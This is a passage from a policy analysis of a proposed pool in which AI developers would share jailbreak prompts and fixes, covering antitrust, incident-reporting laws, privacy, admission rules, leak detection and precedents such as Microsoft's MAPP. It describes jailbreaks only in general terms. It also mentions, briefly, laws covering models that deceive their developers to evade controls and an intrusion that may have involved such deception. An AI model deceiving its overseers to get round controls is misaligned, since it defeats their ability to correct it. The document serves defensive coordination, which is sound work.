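Supporters argue that developers need to respond to threats faster than their lawyers can review each exchange. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office states that developers often notice attacks first, but that legal uncertainty discourages them from responding together. A Just Security article adds that small developers have the fewest lawyers and the least access to existing pools. The group behind the article, the Law Reform Institute, advised the bill's sponsors on the text, so the article is a supporter's case.

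Their best argument is that guidance from the agencies does not bind private plaintiffs, who can recover three times their losses under antitrust law. The risk of such suits is real. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) lists the case among the quarter's notable antitrust developments. But the suit concerns an alleged slowdown, so it gives companies more reason to worry about coordinating releases than about sharing jailbreaks.

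Several current and former officials see no need for an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", a way for large companies to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law already permits legitimate collaboration on safety. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

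Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One said that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another feared that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, whereas agencies can easily revise their guidance. A third doubted that the current agencies would do the job well. At least one contributor was open to an exemption, worrying that explicit coordination without one would be a slippery slope.

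The Chamber had asked about competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so the answers are much better evidence against protecting joint delays than against protecting an exchange of jailbreaks. Congress could pass the part of the bill on information and leave out the part on delays. That would address most of the critics' objections and still give a jailbreak pool nearly everything it needs. Clear guidance that explicitly covered jailbreaks would be a useful start, and the agencies could issue it without waiting for Congress.

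Companies can already get some protection if they accept more formality. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* describes two existing laws:

- **The National Cooperative Research and Production Act** guarantees qualifying joint ventures the rule of reason and limits the damages they may owe. Just Security considers it a poor fit for informal conversations between researchers, but that objection is weaker for a pool with a signed agreement.
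- **Section 708 of the Defense Production Act** offers stronger protection for agreements that the President initiates for national defence. The Attorney General must find the agreement necessary and normally has to publish it. The Trump administration has used this route for munitions and nuclear energy.

A jailbreak pool could work under published rules as long as its records stayed secret. But the President would have to act first, and no published court decision has clarified how far section 708 protects participants.

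### What developers have to report

Some laws require developers to report incidents to a government. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by a lawyer, Tam. Several bills in Congress would add federal incident reporting, but none has become law. The EU's AI Act also requires incident reporting, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for it.

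| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other parts of government |
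| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | A new state oversight office |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights; the code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | The Act requires a report without undue delay; the code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

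A jailbreak does not trigger any of these duties by itself. If a researcher found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and demonstrated it to the developer, the developer would usually not have to report it, because nobody had been hurt. Many near misses would also fall outside the rules. California's law covers some cases of deception that injure no one, but only if they materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke them.

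The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so whether it met the definition in California's law would probably depend on whether the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. Under the European code, a company might instead have to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

Other developers have no right to see the reports. California exempts them from its public-records law, and the state will publish only an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027. EU officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. None of these laws guarantees that a rival will receive the technical details in time to fix its own model. Sending a record to a shared pool also doesn't satisfy a developer's duty to report.

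### Personal data and public records

A user log is harder to share than a prompt because it concerns a person and may include private matters unrelated to the jailbreak, such as questions about a divorce. Cadwalader points out that antitrust clearance does not remove a company's separate duties under privacy law.

Where the 2015 Act applies, it authorizes companies to share cyber threat indicators despite other laws, including privacy law. A company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. If a jailbreak falls outside the Act, ordinary privacy law applies. For European users' data, that generally means the developer needs a lawful basis for sharing, should send no more than the purpose requires, and must follow extra rules when sending data abroad.

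Developers can reduce the problem by sharing limited data about an account instead of its full history. For example, they can run an email address through a hash function, which turns it into a fixed string of characters. Another developer can run its own users' addresses through the same function and look for a match, without receiving a list of names. The data still isn't anonymous, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash them all and see which match, so the strings need protection.

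Public-records laws apply once a developer gives data to a government. The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but it doesn't cover files that only private companies hold, so a journalist can't use it to get jailbreaks that the Forum's members share only with each other. Once a member sends a copy to an agency, the developer needs an exemption to keep it from being released, such as the one for confidential business information. The 2015 Act provides a clearer exemption, but only for data that meets its definitions. The July bill would protect the notices that companies send to the Justice Department about delays, but not a jailbreak that a company sends to another agency. This gap helps explain why Meserole asked Congress for clearer rules on volunteered information.

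### A prompt, a user log and a release date

Suppose a developer finds that a user has a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons. The jailbreak also works on the developer's next model, which is still in testing. An engineer drafts a message to a rival containing the prompt, the user's complete log and the date the new model will go on sale.

The prompt is the safest of the three to share under antitrust law, because the rival can use it to test its own safeguards but not to set prices or plan a product. The engineer should still check the text for names, since users sometimes paste in other people's emails, and should send it through a secure channel. The engineer should leave out the model's reply, because the rival can be told that the prompt worked without being sent instructions for a chemical weapon.

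The log raises few antitrust concerns if it describes one suspected attacker, but the engineer should send only the messages that show the attack and remove the user's name. If other developers need to find the same person among their own users, the company's privacy lawyers can decide which account details to add.

The engineer should remove the release date from the message, because the rival could use it to time its own launch and nobody needs it to fix a jailbreak. If the date was there only to explain the urgency, the engineer can instead ask the rival to keep the prompt secret until the developer confirms that it has a fix. If the developer also wants the rival to postpone its next model, the engineer should stop writing and call a lawyer.

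## Who should be admitted, and what must members contribute?

Admission rules determine which developers can use a pool's data to protect their models and how many people could leak it. A developer with badly defended models may have the most to gain from the data and the least ability to keep it secret. The table shows a strict version of each rule a pool might adopt.

| Choice | A strict rule | What it protects | Whom it shuts out or burdens |
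|---|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Admit only developers whose models could help with a serious attack | Secrecy, by keeping recipients few | Small developers |
| Security standard | Require an outside audit of how the company stores secrets | The data, from thieves | Companies that can't afford the audit |
| Country | Exclude companies whose governments could demand the data | The data, from foreign states | Chinese developers, however careful they are |
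| Open or closed weights | Admit only developers that keep their models on their own computers | Models that nobody can repair after release | Developers that let anyone download their models |
| Contribution duty | Set a minimum for every member | Contributors, from free riders | Companies with few testers |
| Access tiers | Give full prompts only to vetted members | The most dangerous records | Other members, which must rebuild an attack to test it |
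| Permitted uses | Allow safety work only | Contributors' commercial interests | Researchers who want to publish |
| Onward sharing | Ban members from passing data to customers or partners | Secrecy | Businesses that run a member's model themselves |
| Exit | Make leavers delete the prompts and stay bound to secrecy | Records that still work | Companies that a non-member wants to buy |

Admission based on capability works better with a fixed threshold than with a ranking. If a pool admitted only the five developers with the strongest models, a sixth could match this year's best hacking ability next spring and still be excluded. According to Just Security, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that, in mid-2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability.

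An exit rule has to cover what a departing member has already built with the shared data. The company can delete the prompts, but it may have trained its classifier on them, and switching the classifier off would leave its users less protected. It should probably be allowed to keep the classifier.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance's quota

Competing security companies use the Cyber Threat Alliance to exchange signs of computer attacks, such as malicious web addresses. Four companies started it informally in 2014, and it became a formal organization in 2017 with a rule that every member must contribute daily. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017), written by one of the founders, explains that the rule exists because in many exchanges large companies supply most of the data and small ones mostly consume it, which can cause resentment.

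The alliance measured contributions in points. According to Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017), a new sign of an attack earned five points and each piece of context, such as the group behind it, earned ten. Members needed 10,000 points a day. A company could reach that with 2,000 bare web addresses, or with 400 that each came with two pieces of context. In *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it*, Jenkins, the alliance's chief analyst, wrote that contributions also carry the name of the company that sent them, so members have to stand by their data.

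The quota did not stop the alliance from growing. It had 12 contributing members in 2017, 16 in May 2018 (Daniel (2018), in *Defending Against Cyber Threats*), and 32 by February 2021 (Daniel (2021), in *Homeland Cybersecurity*). Its president, Michael Daniel, told SC Media that the alliance had never expelled a member for freeloading or rejected an applicant for failing its criteria. But companies that expected to miss the quota may never have applied, and no similar alliance without a quota exists for comparison.

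Members also came to share more than the rules required. They showed one another their research a day or more before publishing it, under a programme that had covered more than 215 reports since May 2018. Jenkins attributes this to the trust that developed among people who met regularly.

A jailbreak pool shouldn't copy the points system. A member could meet almost any volume quota by having a language model write variants of one jailbreak, which other members could do themselves.

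### VirusTotal's scanner rule

Google's VirusTotal checks suspicious files against many companies' antivirus scanners and shares the results with security companies. Some newer companies paid for this data and used it in their own products without supplying a scanner. In *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016), VirusTotal announced that scanning companies would have to add their own scanners to the public service to keep receiving antivirus results. Companies adding a new scanner would also need a certification or independent reviews that followed the practices of AMTSO, an industry body for testing standards.

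At first the rule drove some companies away. Cylance gave up the results rather than share its scanner, according to a Reuters story published by the broadcaster SBS. The head of AV-TEST, which evaluates security software, predicted in the same story that companies without access would detect fewer threats. Palo Alto Networks said the change didn't affect it, because it used VirusTotal's files but not the other scanners' verdicts, according to SecurityWeek's *VirusTotal Policy Change Rocks Anti-Malware Industry*.

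Some of the newer companies then started contributing. Menn (2016) reported in *CrowdStrike, other cybersecurity firms integrating industry cooperative* that by August, CrowdStrike had added part of its detection system and other excluded companies were revealing more about theirs in the hope of returning. Endgame (2017) added its engine the following February, although it presented the move as a commitment to openness. The evidence doesn't show how many companies left for good.

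VirusTotal's rule is easy to enforce because anyone can see whether a company's scanner is on the site. The nearest equivalent for a jailbreak pool would be to require members to let the pool's staff test new jailbreaks on their models. A start-up that has never discovered a jailbreak could still meet this requirement, and the results would show which developers need a warning.

### Tasks on the linux-distros list

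A Linux distribution is a packaged version of the Linux operating system, such as Debian or Ubuntu. The organizations that make distributions use a private mailing list, linux-distros, to prepare fixes for flaws before the public learns of them, often about a week ahead and at most two. The list was closed to new distributors in early 2017. That June its administrator, who goes by Solar Designer, set nine conditions for joining (*accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*, 2017).

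Applicants need users outside their own organization and at least a year's public record of fixing security flaws within ten days after they become public. If a distributor takes much longer than that, a week's advance notice does little for its users. Someone the community already knows must vouch for the applicant. A distribution that only repackages another must show why it needs to receive the advance notice directly.

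Members also have to contribute work. Solar Designer listed 18 tasks for members of the distros list, including testing patches, checking whether a flaw is already public and watching for leaks. Most had been everyone's job, so nobody felt responsible for them and he often ended up doing them. Two weeks later, he reported that 12 distributors still had no task and nobody had taken responsibility for any of the technical ones. By November 2019, however, specific distributors were handling specific tasks, he wrote in *independent volunteers on distros list* (Solar Designer, 2019). Assigning tasks by name seems to have worked, but slowly.

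Requiring members to do tasks suits a jailbreak pool better than requiring a quota of discoveries, because even a developer whose jailbreaks don't help the others has engineers who can reproduce attacks, remove duplicates or check whether a new classifier blocks harmless requests.

### How far a record may travel

Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels, to tell recipients how far they may share sensitive information. The definitions below come from *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* by FIRST, the international association of incident response teams that maintains the standard. The last column applies them to a jailbreak pool.

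| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use in a jailbreak pool |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the source gave it | Details of an unreleased model, told in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it | A working prompt |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | A fix that business customers must install |
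| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A general warning about a technique |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Published advice |

TLP:RED would be too strict for most prompts, because an engineer who received one couldn't show it to the colleague who trains the classifier. TLP:AMBER would be too loose, because a company that sells AI safeguards could pass prompts to its clients.

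The pool would also have to define "organization" and "community". FIRST allows an "organization" to be as broad as all the members of a sharing group, so one company might think TLP:AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to its own staff, while another might think it allows sharing with the whole pool. If nobody defines the "community" for TLP:GREEN, it means everyone who works in cybersecurity or defence.

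TLP doesn't cover how to store or encrypt information, or whether a recipient may train a classifier on a prompt. But the source can add restrictions, and linux-distros does. Before the agreed date, its members can't tell clients about a flaw or release even an unexplained fix, because an attacker could find the flaw by comparing the old and new code. A jailbreak pool could let members deploy fixes immediately if their classifiers run on their own computers, where attackers can't read them. Cyber Threat Alliance members already put protections in place within minutes, often before an attack becomes public.

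Rules on how members use the data need similar care. *CI ISAC Operating Rules v6.0* (2026), from the Australian sharing body CI-ISAC, forbids members from using what they obtain there to gain any competitive advantage over one another. In a jailbreak pool, a ban this broad could apply to a developer that used a rival's record to make its own model safer and so more attractive to customers. Listing the forbidden uses would be clearer. VirusTotal, for example, bans companies from using its results to compare antivirus products. A jailbreak pool could likewise stop members from advertising that a rival has more jailbreaks on record, since such advertising would hurt the company that reported the most.

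### A two-tier rule

Suppose a pool adopted the following rule:

1. Any company that trains or adapts AI models may join the general tier. It receives warnings about new techniques and fixes that another developer has tested, all marked TLP:GREEN, with the registered developers as the community.
2. Every member lets the pool's staff test new jailbreaks on its models and learns the results.
3. Vetted members also receive full prompts, marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT, for engineers they have named. To qualify, a company needs an outside audit of its storage, a six-month record of acting on general warnings, and no legal duty to give prompts to a government before a fix exists.
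4. Each year a vetted member contributes new techniques, tested fixes or an agreed number of staff days.
5. A member that leaves deletes the prompts, keeps its classifiers and remains bound to secrecy.

If a customer uses a crossword clue to get a bakery's chatbot to reveal a secret recipe, general-tier members learn that word games can extract secrets and receive a set of harmless puzzles for training classifiers. Vetted-tier members receive the exact clue.

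This rule's main weakness is that a warning may be too vague to use or so precise that a skilled attacker could rebuild the jailbreak from it. With hundreds of companies in the general tier, staff would have to assume that attackers will read every warning. Contributors may also share less with so large a group. For *Share and benefit*, Reittinger, Grill and Pernul (2025) interviewed 15 security professionals and found that organizations prefer to share threat data with recipients they know.

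Some demand already exists for an option between full membership and publication. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes plans to make safety tools that are too sensitive for public release available to the wider field. Existing channels could carry some of the warnings. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information-sharing centre, says in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that it already has forums for AI-related threats.

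### A developer with weak safeguards

The public may gain most when the developer with the weakest safeguards improves, which is a strong reason to admit it. But a company that neglects its safeguards may also neglect its computer security. This is only a suspicion, because different teams usually handle the two. FAR.AI's comparison, in which SpaceXAI's model did worst, tested the models but not the companies' ability to keep secrets.

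The two-tier rule would give such a developer fixes immediately and let it earn access to prompts by applying those fixes. The delay in getting prompts would do SpaceXAI little harm at first, since defences against the weaknesses FAR.AI found already exist. It would matter more for a rare jailbreak that gets past every known defence. In that case, pool staff could tell the company that its model is vulnerable and let its engineers work on the prompt on the pool's own computers, without taking a copy.

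The linux-distros condition on speed is also useful here, because a company that ignores warnings for six months would probably ignore jailbreak prompts too. Withholding the prompts from that company would reduce the risk of a leak without making its users much less safe.

### A maker of open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't update copies that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak prompt that works on those copies may work for years, so leaking it would do more lasting damage than leaking one for a closed model. Someone who runs the model privately can also avoid outside safeguards such as classifiers, and Just Security notes that users can cheaply train away the model's refusals. An attacker who can do that doesn't need a jailbreak for that model.

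A developer that releases open weights can still use the data to train its next release, protect the version it runs on its own computers and give other businesses a classifier to run alongside the model. It may also discover jailbreaks that work on closed models. Excluding every company that releases open weights would also be awkward for the Frontier Model Forum, because its members Meta, Google and OpenAI have all done so.

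The two-tier rule would admit the company on the same terms as any other, but it needs two additions. If a classifier trained on full prompts will be downloadable, attackers can test it privately until they find what it misses, so the developer should have the pool check it before release. If a prompt still works on downloaded models after the closed models have a fix, the pool should keep it restricted.

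### A start-up with little to give

A five-person start-up may have no dedicated safety staff, so requiring a quota of new jailbreaks from each member would exclude it or encourage it to submit junk. But if it doesn't have to contribute anything, larger members may resent doing the work, and a company could join mainly to read their warnings.

Experience requirements can also exclude newcomers who have no way to gain that experience. When Solar Designer advised an early applicant to linux-distros to get more involved in the community first, Seifried, who worked on security at Red Hat, asked how anyone could do that when the field had so few ways in. The two-tier rule avoids this problem because a start-up can build its six-month record inside the general tier.

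In that tier, the start-up only has to open its models to testing. If it later wants prompts, it can contribute staff days. In *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*, Daniel (2025) recommends that companies share what they produce better than their peers. For example, a start-up that makes a medical chatbot might supply harmless medical questions that classifiers often block by mistake.

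The audit is the bigger obstacle, because its cost doesn't fall in proportion to a company's size. The pool could pay for it or let the start-up work with prompts on the pool's computers. Many start-ups won't need prompts. If a start-up rents a model that runs on a larger developer's computers, the developer can repair the model for everyone, much as a repackaged Linux distribution can get fixes from the original. A start-up that adapts an open-weight model has a better case for receiving prompts, because nobody else will repair its copy.

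### A Chinese laboratory

A pool that leaves out Chinese developers leaves their users and potential victims less protected. The linux-distros list faced a similar choice in October 2023, when Xu (2023, *linux-distros membership application of openEuler*) applied on behalf of a distribution supported by Huawei and other Chinese companies. Solar Designer found that openEuler met almost all the conditions but thought it best not to admit it for the time being.

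One concern was American sanctions on Huawei. Solar Designer thought they didn't apply to the list but expected fear of them to discourage people from taking part. Another concern was a Chinese rule from 2021. Seletskiy (2023), who runs CloudLinux, understood it to require reporting product flaws, including their technical characteristics, to the Chinese government within two days, but said he didn't know the exact terms. It is unclear whether the rule covers jailbreaks. European law was also moving towards requiring reports to a government agency within 24 hours, but for flaws that attackers were already using.

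A jailbreak pool would have a weaker legal position than linux-distros. Supporters of openEuler argued that American export rules treat information as public if the sender intends to publish it, and linux-distros publishes reported flaws within two weeks. That argument wouldn't apply to a pool that keeps prompts secret indefinitely. The pool's American members might also contribute less if it admitted developers they accuse of copying their models.

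The two-tier rule would therefore give a Chinese laboratory warnings and fixes but probably no prompts. The ban on receiving prompts should depend on the laboratory's legal duties, so that it ends if the law changes or the government grants an exemption. The same test should apply to American companies, since Chinese developers could reasonably worry about what Washington can demand. A laboratory that doesn't trust an American pool with an unreleased model might find even the testing duty hard to accept. A sensible compromise would be to test only models already on sale.

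### An outside research group

Independent researchers find many of the jailbreaks that developers need to know about, and they have no competing product to sell. But they have no users to protect with the data, and their careers may depend on publishing. Access could even make their work harder, because if a researcher reads the pool's records and later discovers a similar jailbreak independently, the members may suspect a leak when the researcher publishes it.

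The linux-distros list began admitting independent volunteers in 2017, first Tavis Ormandy and later Jason Donenfeld. In 2019 Solar Designer removed both for inactivity, which he attributed to their work on other projects. Only two people were involved, but their inactivity suggests that standing membership is less useful to researchers than access for a particular job.

As written, the two-tier rule would exclude research groups because they don't develop or adapt models. The rule should add a guest status for them. Guests could submit a jailbreak and learn which models it affects. If the pool hired them to test a fix, they could also receive prompts for a limited time. They should remain free to publish what they find independently, under the pool's ordinary disclosure terms.

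### Would the pool become a cartel?

If a few large developers share data that makes their products safer, they could use the pool to keep smaller rivals out. Critics made this charge against VirusTotal. SecurityWeek argued that established antivirus companies controlled both of its new entry conditions, which would exclude most newer companies. VirusTotal's conditions were somewhat more open than SecurityWeek described, since it accepted independent reviews as well as certification. But AMTSO, whose members were almost all antivirus companies and testers, set the standards for those reviews.

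The Cyber Threat Alliance gave its founding members automatic seats on its board and committees. Daniel has also said that customers choosing a security company should consider how well it cooperates with others. If hospitals and governments chose AI models this way, an excluded developer could lose sales even if its model were as safe as members' models.

Daniel responds to concerns about competition by arguing that companies that share data compete on how well they use it rather than how much they have. The alliance he leads uses this argument to recruit members, but it is plausible for jailbreaks. AI developers don't sell their jailbreak records, so sharing them removes little competition. Access to the records doesn't guarantee a safer product, as Google's results in FAR.AI's test show.

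A pool is much more open to the charge of shutting out competitors if it restricts fixes than if it restricts prompts. Members have a good reason to limit who sees a working jailbreak prompt, but far less reason to hide a tested fix or a list of harmless questions that classifiers tend to block. Withholding these from a small competitor would mostly protect the members' sales while leaving the competitor's users exposed.

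Members should also not decide alone who gets in. People who don't work for any member could judge applications by published conditions, give written reasons within a fixed time and hear appeals. One way to check a refusal is to ask whether the pool would have refused the same applicant if it didn't compete with members. The openEuler application was at least public, so anyone could see how close it came to meeting the conditions and why it failed. Written security reasons for a refusal would also protect members, because neither the 2015 cybersecurity law nor the July 2026 bill shields a boycott.

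## How can a pool detect rule-breaking and punish it?

A member can break a pool's rules in four main ways. It can withhold data it promised to share, store other members' data carelessly, use that data for a forbidden purpose, or pass it to someone outside the pool. Most of these breaches leave traces the pool's staff can look for, but withholding leaves very few.

| Breach | Example | Evidence it leaves | What can detect it |
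|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding data | A bakery learns that a crossword clue gets secrets out of its chatbot and tells nobody | Almost none outside the company | Comparison with incidents that surface later |
| Careless storage | The bakery keeps the pool's prompts in a folder that all its staff can open | Loose permissions, stray copies | Audits, decoy files |
| Forbidden use | The bakery trains a more capable chatbot on a florist's records, or leaks them to embarrass the florist | Training files inside the company, or a news story with no clear source | Audits, marked copies |
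| Passing data on | The bakery sends the prompts to a consultant | A copy in the wrong hands | Access logs, marked copies, decoy records |

### Tools for detecting breaches

Access logs record who opened which file and when. If an engineer who normally reads five prompts a week downloads 400 in one night, the pool's staff can ask why. Logs work best when the prompts stay on the pool's own computers. Once a member downloads a copy, the pool has to rely on that member's logs. Logs also don't show whether someone photographed a screen.

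The pool can also give each member a slightly different copy of a prompt. Suppose a prompt has three places where either of two wordings works, such as "six letters" or "6 letters". That allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, enough for six members to have one each. If the prompt turns up on a public forum, its wording points to the member whose copy got out. The pool must first check that every version still works, because a small change can break a jailbreak. Members who compare copies can find the differences, and anyone can erase them by having a language model rewrite the prompt. The wording also doesn't show whether the member leaked its copy or had it stolen.

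A decoy is a false record that nobody outside the pool should have. For example, the pool could add an invented account name to a list of suspected attackers. Members would search for it among their users and find nothing. If the name later appeared in a list that an outside company was selling, that list probably came from the pool. A false jailbreak would be a worse decoy, since members would waste time testing it and might train their classifiers on it.

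Auditors can easily check who can open a folder, but it is harder to check what a company did with the contents. The Frontier Model Forum lets members use shared information to generate training data that closes a known safety gap, so finding a rival's prompt in a training set doesn't prove a breach. The auditor would have to find out what the training was for. The Forum's public accounts describe no such audits.

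### Why withholding is hardest to see

A member that shares nothing in a given month may be hiding jailbreaks, or it may have found none because its safeguards are strong or its testing team is small. It may also have missed an incident in its own files, as Anthropic once did for seven months. A member can also hold back without breaking the rules outright, by sharing a record late or describing it too vaguely for anyone to use.

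A pool can sometimes find out later that a developer withheld information. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak in October, along with a dated email showing that she reported it to the developer in March, the pool can check whether the developer passed it on. But this works only for flaws that someone outside the developer also knows about.

A pool could rely less on luck to catch members who withhold reports by paying outside testers to find real jailbreaks and report them to members through the ordinary channels, without mentioning the pool. If a tester sends one member ten jailbreaks and only four reach the pool by the deadline, the pool's staff have a reason to investigate and a rough idea of how much that member holds back. Members would have to agree to such tests in advance. The pool would depend mostly on employees willing to report their employer when a member hides flaws that only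 its own staff know about.

### The game when withholding can go unnoticed

In the earlier game between two developers, sharing a record lowered a developer's payoff by 2, receiving one raised it by 5, and both stopped sharing for good once either withheld. Sharing was worthwhile if a developer gave next month's payoffs a weight *w* of at least 0.4. This result assumed that each developer always noticed when the other withheld. Here we assume instead that it notices with probability *q* each month.

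Sharing forever is still worth 3 / (1 − *w*). Let *V* be the value of withholding every month until the other developer notices. The withholder gets 5 now and, with probability 1 − *q*, starts next month in the same position:

*V* = 5 + *w*(1 − *q*)*V*, so *V* = 5 / (1 − *w*(1 − *q*)).

Sharing is at least as good when 3 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 5 / (1 − *w*(1 − *q*)), which simplifies to

*w* ≥ 2 / (2 + 3*q*).

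For any cost *c* and benefit *b*, the threshold is *c* / (*c* + (*b* − *c*)*q*).

| Chance of detection each month (*q*) | Average months until detection | Lowest *w* at which sharing holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.93 |

Even a threshold of 0.73 is within easy reach of companies that expect to exchange records for years.

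False accusations make sharing harder to sustain. Suppose the other developer also has a probability *f* each month of wrongly deciding that an honest partner has withheld data, and ending the exchange. The threshold becomes 2 / (2 + 3*q* − 5*f*). With *q* at 0.25, a 5% chance of a false accusation raises the threshold from 0.73 to 0.8. At 15% it reaches 1, and no developer would share, however patient it was. A pool that punishes members on weak evidence can therefore do more harm than one that leaves some withholding unpunished.

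The punishment doesn't have to be permanent. With *w* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.25, a four-month suspension is enough to deter withholding. Withholding once saves 2 but brings a one-in-four chance of losing 3 a month for four months. The expected loss is 0.25 × 3 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66), or about 2.3.

Such mild penalties work because a member gains little by withholding one record. Selling a rival's prompts might bring in far more. At *w* = 0.9, all the future months of sharing are worth 27, so a one-in-four chance of losing them means an average loss of 6.75. That would deter a member from a sale worth 5 but not from one worth 50. For leaks and forbidden uses, a pool also needs contracts that let harmed members claim damages.

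### Microsoft's Active Protections Program

Microsoft has run a sharing scheme with penalties since 2008. Its Active Protections Program gives makers of security software the details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the fixes are released. Van Horenbeeck (2012), who managed the programme, explained that attackers had been studying Microsoft's monthly updates to work out which flaws they repaired, and that security companies were losing time doing the same. Partners receive a technical description, instructions for detecting an attack, and often a proof of concept, a harmless file that triggers the flaw so that they can test their defences. Microsoft sends this material only as early as partners need it, which limits the damage from a leak. It also asks partners every month how they used the material.

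In March 2012 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Two days later, code that used the flaw to crash unpatched machines appeared in public. According to Microsoft's *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012), the code's details appeared to match information the company had sent its partners.

Suspicion had first fallen on the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and had reported this one to Microsoft in August 2011. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Slams Windows Exploit Code Disclosure* recounts how Luigi Auriemma, who found the flaw, defended the Initiative by pointing out that the leaked program dated from November 2011 and contained what looked like a reference to Microsoft's security team. This accidental mark suggested that the file came from Microsoft or one of its partners. But if every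 partner had received the same file, the mark couldn't show which of them had leaked it. Marking each partner's copy differently would have helped identify the source.

In May, Microsoft removed a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. Wee (2012) added in *MAPP Update* that Microsoft had strengthened its controls. Microsoft would not say how it had identified DPTech or what the firm had done, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. Secrecy may have protected its detection methods, but it left outsiders unable to judge whether the decision was fair. Microsoft could withhold its reasons because the data was its own. A pool of rivals that expelled a member without giving reasons would probably lose the other members' trust.

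The evidence was weaker in 2025. Microsoft told partners about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software for organizations, on June 24, July 3 and July 7. It first saw attackers trying to exploit them on July 7. *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, by Satter, reports that some experts took the timing as a sign that a partner had misused the information. But attackers could have learned of the flaws in another way. Beijing denied involvement, and Microsoft would not discuss the state of its investigation.

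Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to several Chinese companies. The limit covers partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to their governments, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). This let Microsoft reduce a risk without proving who was responsible. The change is better understood as an access rule than as a punishment, because it also affected companies that may have done nothing wrong.

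Under its current rules, Microsoft gives information earlier to partners it trusts more. Partners with a legal duty to disclose flaws receive general information six hours before the monthly update. The next tier receives guidance 24 hours ahead, and experienced partners that share threat data and use the guidance well receive it five days ahead. A few invited partners help test the guidance. Each partner must send feedback 10 days after an update and, after 30 days, report which flaws it has protected customers against. Partners that fall short of the programme's minimum objectives risk suspension and possibly expulsion.

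The reports can expose a partner that takes data and does nothing with it, but they would not reveal a leak. The tiers also make it possible to punish any partner above the lowest tier by demoting it instead of expelling it. Microsoft's rules are inconsistent about where new partners start. A table puts all of them in the six-hour tier, but the text puts those without a disclosure duty in the 24-hour tier. A jailbreak pool that reduced access as a penalty would need clearer rules, because a member could dispute a demotion if it was unclear which tier it belonged in.

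### INPO and the Peach Bottom plant

The American nuclear industry punishes poor performers mainly by embarrassing their chief executives. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO inspects its members' plants and rates them from 1 (best) to 5.

*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) describes how INPO used the ratings, drawing on Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. At an annual closed meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives every utility's rating by name, starting with the best. Those at the bottom then faced a frank discussion of their problems in front of their peers. One executive called this "management by embarrassment".

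INPO originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but executives worried about the risks of blunt written criticism, and the reports became so tactful that readers learned little from them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. A later head of INPO said this made discussions more candid, which is plausible even though he was defending his own organization. A jailbreak pool could likewise keep detailed findings private while showing every member's chief executive a simple score for each company, such as the share of test reports it passed on in time.

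INPO's best-known confrontation was with Philadelphia Electric over its Peach Bottom plant. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described its history in a January 1988 letter to the company's board. The company's president (Austin 1988) forwarded the letter to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

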